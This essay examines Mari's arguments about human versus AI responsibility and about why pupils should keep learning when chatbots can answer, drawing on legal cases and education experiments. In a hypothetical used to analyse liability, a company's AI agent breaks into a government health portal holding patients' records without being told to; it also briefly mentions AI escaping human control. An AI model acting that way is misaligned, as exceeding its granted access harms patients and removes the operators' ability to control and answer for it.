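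Conversation, which Descartes used as a test to tell people from machines, no longer separates them. One could conclude that chatbots have minds, or that Descartes chose a poor test. Mari doesn't choose between these conclusions, and his point that people have lost a familiar way of describing what is special about them holds either way. So far the change has mostly been in the machines around people, though the word "leap" makes it sound as if people themselves had changed.

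### From being alive to being responsible

Mari's Plato book for Il Sole 24 Ore asks whether machines that can hold a dialogue undermine the traditional idea of the human being as the one that thinks. His earlier Dostoevsky book for the same newspaper, on responsibility, provides the answer. Giordani explained the connection in Trento. People once believed physical strength set them apart, but from the wheel onwards they found that machines were stronger. Then they pointed to thought, but now something expresses similar thoughts in their own language, so they are left with responsibility.

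Mari and Bertolotti had been writing about this since 2023, when they published *Intelligenza artificiale e ir(responsabilità umane)* (2023) in Varese Focus. In an article for Il Sole 24 Ore in the same year, they wrote about why artificial intelligences can become "adult, but not responsible". The slides that Mari showed in October 2025 reduce the argument to a few lines:

1. People, unlike artificial entities, are alive, and therefore their resources are limited.
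2. Therefore they are, or should be, responsible for those resources.
3. People can make artificial entities autonomous, but the entities remain morally irresponsible.
4. It will matter less and less whether a person or an artificial entity did something, and more and more who is responsible for it.

Like living things, AI agents can have limited resources. A company may allow an agent one hour and €50 worth of computing. But if the agent wastes them, the company can give it another €50 or start again with a copy, whereas a person who wastes ten years cannot get them back. The important difference is therefore that a life is irreplaceable. Mari expressed this better in Castronno, where he said that people live in time, grow old, are unique and cannot be cloned.

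The step from there to responsibility is harder. The slides begin with responsibility for one's own resources, such as time and effort, and end with responsibility for things that affect other people. These are different, since a hermit can waste his life without harming anyone. In Castronno, Mari filled part of the gap by saying that people developed the concept of responsibility to live together and to live their finite lives well. That is a plausible account of why they needed the concept, but it does not settle what else it applies to. People probably learned to count to keep track of animals and grain, but they can also count stars.

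Being alive is not enough for responsibility either. A dog is alive, grows old and is irreplaceable, but if it bites the postman, people blame its owner, presumably because the dog cannot consider reasons not to bite. Philosophers and lawyers usually tie responsibility to abilities of this kind. Songhorian, in *Ragionamento morale e intelligenza artificiale*, bases moral rationality on intentionality, value and responsibility, and contrasts it with a computational rationality that aims at efficiency, consistency and prediction. The criminal lawyer Vincenzo Muscatiello holds that criminal responsibility depends on free will, consciousness and intention.

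In March 2024, Mari's argument looked more like theirs. He said that freedom is a commitment and that people cannot delegate the responsibility that comes with it to artificial things. In his report for VareseNews, Mancino added the criminal law rule that nobody can be guilty of a crime without the capacity to understand and to will.

That version is hard to reconcile with Mari's view of understanding. If responsibility depends on understanding and intentions, and nobody knows whether chatbots have them, then nobody can be sure that chatbots are not responsible. Basing responsibility on life avoids this problem, because everyone agrees that chatbots are not alive. But that argument also requires that only living things can be responsible, which Mari has not shown.

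### Companies and legal persons

Companies are an obvious counterexample. A company is not alive and does not grow old, yet a court can order it to pay for the damage it causes. Mari could answer that his slide is about moral responsibility and that companies have only the legal kind, or that there are always living people behind a company. Both answers are reasonable. But when a patient's records leak or a car hits a cyclist, people mostly need to know who has to stop the harm and pay for it, and a company can do both.

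If the law can treat a company as a person, it could in principle treat an AI system as one. Mari and his co-authors refer readers to *AI as legal persons* (2025), by Novelli, Floridi, Sartor and Teubner, for an introduction to that debate. La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *L'intelligenza artificiale non diventi mai una persona giuridica* discusses a Missouri bill that would forbid legal personhood for AI, and defends the ban, arguing that AI differs from human thought in kind and not in degree.

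A more practical reason for caution is that if a company could register its AI agent as a legal person, it might leave victims of the agent's mistakes to seek compensation from a program with no money. This concern applies whether or not the program thinks or is alive. It gives Mari's conclusion, that people should ask who is responsible, stronger support than his own premises do.

In February 2026 Mari and his co-authors allowed that society might one day accept explanations of a chatbot's behaviour in terms of its purposes. They added in a note that this would be a step towards treating chatbots as subjects. It need not also be a step towards blaming them, since people explain a dog's behaviour by what it wants and still hold its owner responsible for any damage.

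### Who did it and who answers for it

The last line of the argument is a prediction, and it already has important exceptions. At the LIUC conference, the private-law professor Fiorenzo Festi pointed out that Italy's new AI law lets courts use AI for organisation and for searching earlier rulings, but leaves decisions to human magistrates. Making an official responsible for a machine's verdict would not be enough, because a human has to do the judging.

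On the 2024 festival panel that Mari opened, Luca Tremolada of Il Sole 24 Ore proposed that articles should carry a notice, like the leaflet in a packet of medicine, stating how much of the work AI had done. He thought newspapers owed this to their readers out of respect.

Mari's prediction holds up better where only the result counts. Elena Falletti, who teaches AI and law at LIUC, told the conference about a lawyer who had filed a badly made AI-generated document. A court in Turin penalised the lawyer in September 2025. It made no difference that a chatbot had written the text, because the lawyer could have read it before filing it.

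In a much harder hypothetical case, an AI company sends its own agent to collect public health statistics, and the agent breaks into a government portal that holds patients' records. Nobody told it to break in, and the government finds out only three months later.

Reproaching the agent would achieve nothing. Most people would rightly attribute the breach to the company, since it made the model and ran the agent. This fits Mari's prediction. But it is less clear which living person would be responsible. Some employees trained the model, others gave the agent its task, and others decided what it could reach on the internet. If none of them told it to enter the portal, there may be no single employee who deserves the blame. The company can still be held to account, so it is more useful here to start from the company than from the living individual Mari starts with.

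The three-month delay would also matter, because the government could not demand an answer from anybody while it did not know there was anything to ask about. The kind of responsibility Mari wants depends on records of what agents do and on a duty to report their failures.

Responsibility also depends on who had control. A professor quoted by VareseNews (2025) told an audience that Italian law regards AI as a tool, so whoever uses it is always responsible. That rule suits the Turin lawyer, but it would be harsh on a small firm whose hired agent broke into a government website because of how another company had trained it. Muscatiello (2025), in *L'euristica del quasi (il diritto penale algoritmico)*, imagines a future in which human decisions increasingly derive from AI, and expects serious consequences for the theory of guilt. An official who approves 400 machine recommendations a day may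 be formally responsible for decisions over which they have very little control.

### Teaching machines, regulating them and fearing them

Mari holds developers responsible for what they teach their machines. In Castronno he cited the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and said its instructions are ethical as well as technical. He said that building a machine is no longer enough and that people have to ask what they are teaching it.

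That question follows from the comparison with a child's education that he takes from Turing. It also makes the third line of his argument harder to defend without further explanation. If training could teach a model to weigh reasons for and against an action, the model would have an ability that the dog lacks. The company that trained the model would still be responsible for the result, having chosen what to teach it. Publishing a document like the Model Spec adds to that responsibility, because critics can compare what OpenAI's models do with what OpenAI said it wanted to teach them.

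Mari's advice on regulation has mainly been about words. He complained to the lawyers that the legal definition of AI could cover almost any software. This is somewhat overstated for the European Union's AI Act, on which Italian law depends, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. His preferred term, "machine learning", would define the law's scope more clearly, but it would leave out older expert systems, even though a badly designed one can also cause a family to lose a benefit.

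Catastrophic risk hardly comes up in Mari's interviews and talks. In January 2023 he cited *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, known for arguing that machines more intelligent than people could escape human control. Mari used only its estimate of how fast the economy has grown: the world economy took 200,000 years to double among hunter-gatherers, 1,000 years among farmers and fewer than ten years today. Asked whether people should be worried, he replied that tools like ChatGPT could be fantastic amplifiers of people's intellectual abilities, as long as everyone learned to recognise reliable information.

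Bostrom's subject is directly relevant to Mari's, because people can take responsibility for a system in any useful sense only while they can stop it or put right what it has done. A company whose agent has broken into a health portal can still switch the agent off, but if an AI system escaped human control altogether, knowing which company was responsible would not restore that control.

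## Why and how people should go on learning when chatbots can answer

One reason to go on learning is responsibility. A lawyer who is responsible for a document that a chatbot wrote can check it only by knowing some law. In their February 2026 article for teachers, Mari and colleagues give a different reason, which is that learning makes people better, partly through the effort it takes. Three of the nine authors work in schools or technical colleges and one works for a company, so the proposal does not come only from universities.

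### The gym and the square roots

The authors return to Plato's *Phaedrus*, where King Thamus also warns that people who can read about many things without a teacher will think themselves very learned and mostly know nothing. Few people would hold this against writing today, but the authors keep the general point that a tool can strengthen or weaken people. They also quote the American writer Joshua Foer, who explains Plato's worry by saying that a text cannot question its reader or argue back. A chatbot can do both, so that objection does not apply to it, but the warning about people who wrongly think themselves learned applies to chatbots at least as well as to writing.

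The authors observe that anyone who needs a hundred square roots will use a computer and will not worry about becoming more stupid. School is different because the teacher already has the answer and wants the pupil to change by finding it. If only the result mattered, it would be rational for pupils to get a passage of Seneca translated with as little effort as possible.

The authors think it would be short-sighted for schools to respond by teaching pupils to use the new tools, because tools change quickly, become easier to use and increasingly operate on their own. In September 2023, for example, Mari used two plugins in his conversations with ChatGPT, one to read web pages and one to draw diagrams. OpenAI withdrew plugins the following year, so a course on them would soon have been out of date.

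The promise "study and you will get a good job" may not last either. People once learned skills to survive, and later to run the machines that made them comfortable. If machines can provide that comfort without people's help, this reason to learn weakens too. But it was never the only reason. Pupils at a *liceo classico*, the Italian high school for classics, struggle with Greek grammar though they hardly expect to need it at work.

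Mari and his co-authors compare learning to walking in the mountains or exercising in a gym, where the effort is part of the experience and gives it value. Nobody who wanted to get fit would send a substitute to the gym, and pupils who want to improve themselves contradict that aim if they send a chatbot to learn for them.

The comparison with exercise is correct in that nobody can acquire another person's fitness, but it doesn't show that all effort is worth keeping. People who drive to the gym still benefit from exercising there, and a pupil who spends an hour looking for a definition may gain nothing from the search.

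It also leaves open what "better" means. The authors mention the Greek ideal of the *kalos kagathos*, the "beautiful and good" person, and accept that it has no single meaning and that schools would have to discuss values openly. That is candid, but a military academy and a drama school can both claim to make people better, so the word alone won't help anyone choose what to teach.

### Attitudes first, content as the means

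The authors' more definite proposal is about attitudes (*attitudini*), which are dispositions people can learn, such as critical thinking, problem solving and working with others. They prefer this word to the more usual *competenze*, partly because *competenze* shares its origin with the verb "to compete". They say good teachers have always developed attitudes, but almost as a side effect, on the reasoning that "they pay me to teach you Greek or electrical engineering" and the rest is voluntary. They want developing attitudes to become the teacher's main aim, with Greek or electrical engineering as the means.

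The authors would add nothing new to the timetable, rejecting both a separate subject called critical thinking and simply more science and technology. This is sensible because people have to think critically about something, and a pupil who knows nothing about vaccines will struggle to judge an article about them.

Their second example is a problem, however, because an apprentice electrician needs to know which wire is live, no matter how good his attitudes are. The authors acknowledge that pupils at vocational schools have had good reason to expect their technical knowledge to be useful in itself, so the reversal suits the *liceo* better than vocational schools. The lawyer needs content too, because nobody can establish whether a court ruling exists by critical thinking alone.

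Attitudes are not safe from automation either. If employers stop paying for knowledge because chatbots have it, they may also stop paying for problem solving when chatbots do that well. The only argument left for attitudes would then be that they make people better, and they don't always do that. A successful swindler is creative, communicates well and often works well in a team. The authors do say that teachers should also help pupils develop values, but they give this much less space.

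### The pupil who only wants the homework done

Mari's account of motivation draws on self-determination theory, developed by the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. The theory holds that people's motivation depends on three needs, which are competence (feeling able to do things), autonomy (feeling that their choices are their own) and relatedness (feeling that they belong with others). According to Tridente, Mari and Sancassani asked in their March 2025 article which uses of chatbots satisfy these needs and which frustrate them. They combined the theory with Mihály Csíkszentmihályi's idea of "flow", complete absorption in a task neither too easy nor too hard. Mari lists a later piece with a title stating that flow with chatbots is possible.

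For example, the theory suggests that a pupil stuck on an equation will feel more competent if she asks a chatbot for a hint and then solves it herself. If she copies the answer, she mostly learns that she needs the chatbot. Relatedness is easy to lose because a chatbot is always available and classmates are not. A teacher could protect it by having three pupils share one chatbot and argue about its answers.

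The 2025 article was about intrinsic motivation, doing something for its own sake. In 2026 Mari and his co-authors considered only extrinsic motivation, doing something for a further result. Deci and Ryan rank extrinsic motives by how far people have made them their own. A pupil may study to avoid a bad mark, to avoid feeling ashamed, or because she values the person studying will help her become. The gym comparison appeals to the last of these motives.

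It therefore works on pupils who already want to improve. The authors imagine another pupil who tells the chatbot to do his homework "so I have more time to do what interests me". They doubt that frightening him with the prospect of becoming useless will help, and they leave the problem for another occasion. This is a serious gap, because he is the pupil who most needs persuading.

The gym suggests one answer. If employers hired people on the strength of a certificate for press-ups, and nobody checked who had done them, many people would send a substitute. Schools create a similar incentive when they give marks for essays written at home. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, set out a model in which a student tries to get the most from a sum like this:

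*a* × knowledge + *b* × essay quality − cost of effort

A chatbot can write a student's essay without adding to the student's knowledge. Students delegate the work if the chatbot's essay is good enough compared with the one they would write, and the more they value knowledge, the better it has to be. Mari tries to persuade students to value knowledge more. A teacher can also make the homework essay matter less to them by giving the marks for what they do in class without help.

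### Guidelines instead of bans

In his slides of October 2025, Mari advises schools that banning chatbots is not very effective and that hoping to detect reliably whether and how someone has used them is unrealistic. He recommends guidelines for four tasks, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. using chatbots well;
2. teaching people to use them well;
3. teaching well with them;
4. helping people to learn well with them.

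He is largely right about detection. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, a detector flagged 86% of the text from students who had AI do the work for them, compared with 21% from those who used it to help them understand. It also flagged 7% of the text from the group that was not allowed AI, through either cheating or false alarms. Such a tool can distinguish between groups, but a teacher cannot rely on it to be sure whether AI wrote a particular essay. Teachers' own impressions are unreliable too. Galli's *L’intelligenza artificiale nella didattica* (2025) cites an Italian survey in which 35.6% of teachers thought their students never used generative AI, while only 17% of students said they had not.

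It is less clear whether guidelines work. Contractor and Reyes review six experiments that steered learners towards better uses of the same AI tool. Two relied on written guidance. One of these raised later test scores by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average), but the other only reduced how often learners pasted in questions and left exam scores unchanged. Three of the other four, which built the guidance into the tool or the task, raised scores. One required pupils to take notes, and a rule like that probably helps more than written advice.

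In 2025, Italy's education ministry issued guidelines on AI in schools for head teachers, office staff, teachers and students (*Linee guida per l’introduzione dell’Intelligenza Artificiale nelle Istituzioni scolastiche*). They contain a framework for adopting AI responsibly, operating instructions and advice on reducing risks, so they deal more with procedure than with Mari's question of why anyone should learn.

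*L'IA entra in classe* (2025), a commentary on the guidelines by the school publisher Rizzoli Education, treats pupils' research with a chatbot as riskier than simpler uses, because chatbots make things up. It treats marking homework with a chatbot as high-risk. Mari instead ranks tasks by difficulty. Because marking with a chatbot is very easy, a school needs to think about risk as well.

Teachers have said little in public about Mari's proposals. In a May 2023 column for VareseNews, not written in reply to him, a teacher said that schools had felt no need for AI and that explaining its responsible use would take hours away from their subjects. Mari does not want to add a new subject, which partly meets this complaint. But rethinking how to teach every existing subject would also take time, and the nine authors do not say where teachers would find it.

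### Planning a lecture with ChatGPT

Mari's September 2023 conversation on problem solving is a worked example of the third task. He asks ChatGPT to summarise and criticise an encyclopaedia entry, then to plan a one-hour lecture for a high school class. ChatGPT proposes a title, "Cracking the Code", and eight topics. Mari asks for a mind map, then asks ChatGPT to add examples and make the layout more readable. He also requests a five-question quiz and a funny dialogue between two children, one of whom prefers to walk around problems as she would a puddle.

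Mari directs the work well, and each request is more specific than "write me a lecture". He checks the replies less carefully. When he asks for something about Einstein that avoids stereotypes, ChatGPT includes the legend that Einstein did not speak until he was four. Mari answers "Ok, clear" and moves on.

The quiz does not fit well with what he now recommends. One question is who said that imagination is more important than knowledge, which a pupil can answer without solving any problem. The warm-up game is closer to his later ideas. Pupils stand in a circle, grasp hands across it and have to untangle themselves without letting go.

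At the end he asks ChatGPT to correct his English. It rewrites "The subject is huge", which was fine, and misses "two improvements to suggests" and his use of "conceive" for "convince". A pupil practising the language would not have noticed ChatGPT's errors.

Careless use of this kind of help may affect a whole class. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes a ten-week trial in Turkey in 2025 with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students. Researchers gave an AI assistant to some teachers, who used it mainly to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams. Their students found lessons slightly less enjoyable, interesting and important than other students did. Average achievement did not change overall, but it fell among students of teachers whose classes had done worse before the trial.

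The cause is uncertain because the researchers did not observe the lessons, and teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools. One of the researchers, Alp Sungu, suspects that stronger teachers treat the output as a first draft. Mari treated the mind map this way, but not the Einstein output.

### The studies he dismisses and cites

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is perhaps the most talked-about study of chatbots and thinking. In a note, Mari and his co-authors call it one of the weakest in its methods, partly because it had only about fifty participants. The researchers divided 54 people into three groups, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Over three sessions, the ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions and had trouble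 quoting their own essays. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it. Their connectivity rose, but not to the level of people who had worked unaided from the start.

The criticism is fair. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the design needed about 159 participants and show that the original paper contradicts itself on the direction of one result from the fourth session. Kosmyna herself warned against reading too much into the study. She told Nature magazine, in an article reprinted as Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, that more connectivity is not necessarily better. The small sample makes the findings uncertain, but they could still be true.

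Mari and his co-authors are much less strict with a paper they agree with. They reject an experiment with 54 participants, but write that Kasneci, Sessler and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT for Good?*, experimentally confirmed some of the worries about handing thought over to machines. *ChatGPT for Good?* is a commentary that reviews other people's research and has no participants of its own. On this point, Kasneci and colleagues say only that effortless answers "could negatively impact" critical thinking and problem solving.

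Better evidence for the same worry was available in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey help with mathematics from GPT-4. A version that worked like ordinary ChatGPT raised students' marks in practice sessions by 48%, but after the researchers took it away, those students scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A second version, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, raised practice marks by 127% and largely avoided the later harm.

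Contractor and Reyes found a benefit even from ordinary chatbots. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. All the students then took tests without help. Those who had been allowed AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later. Students who had AI write for them lost their advantage by the second test, but they were only 9% of the AI users, too few for a firm conclusion.

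Both experiments support Mari's view that the question is how people use chatbots rather than whether they do. In the second, students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, enjoyed the task more, and learned more. This corrects the gym comparison, because the effort they saved was apparently not the most important for learning.

Research also describes pupils like the one in Mari's homework example. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI use lowered exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but took as long as everyone else did no worse. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) reports that an AI tutor for mathematical proofs improved homework but not exam results. Students who used its chatbot often tended to score lower in exams, particularly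 if they had little confidence in their own ability. A feature that reviewed students' proofs helped these less confident students in the final exam, which fits the idea that a tool should build students' sense of competence.

These experiments tested mathematics and factual or conceptual knowledge. They did not measure whether pupils became more critical or better at working together, so Mari's central claim about attitudes remains untested.

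### Bloom's result and what is left for the teacher

On one of Mari's slides, an imaginary student asks what role remains for teachers, given "Bloom's 2 sigma problem". In 1984 the American educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that students with individual tutors scored two standard deviations ("sigmas") above those in ordinary classes. He challenged researchers to find a way of teaching groups that worked as well. The 2026 article expresses the hope that AI tutors guided by teachers might provide a solution.

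The paper says that Bloom's tutored students did better than 95% of the others. If scores follow a bell curve, the correct figure is about 98%. The 95% is the share of people within two standard deviations of the average on either side, which leaves out the 2.5% at the bottom, whom the tutored students also outperformed.

The bigger problem is that later tutoring programmes have produced much smaller gains than Bloom reported. Contractor and Reyes cite an average gain of 0.29 standard deviations from structured human tutoring, about a seventh of Bloom's figure. The last column of this table, calculated from a bell curve, shows how an average student who had the help would compare with students who didn't, as the share of them that student would outscore.

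| Kind of help | Gain in standard deviations | Share beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom's individual tutoring | 2.00 | 98% |
| Structured human tutoring, average | 0.29 | 61% |
| AI access in Contractor and Reyes, same day | 0.28 | 61% |
| AI access in Contractor and Reyes, a week later | 0.21 | 58% |
| AI in 14 other studies, average | 0.19 | 58% |

The student's question is therefore less threatening than it sounds, since neither human tutors nor chatbots usually produce gains large enough to make classroom teaching look pointless. Teachers may also do best by working with the software. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) compared human tutoring alone with tutoring that used Google's teaching model, LearnLM, in a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils who had the model's help solved 66.2% of new problems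 on later topics, against 60.7% for those tutored by humans alone. Several of the human tutors said they had learned new ways of teaching from the questions the model drafted. The trial was small, however, and Google was testing its own product.
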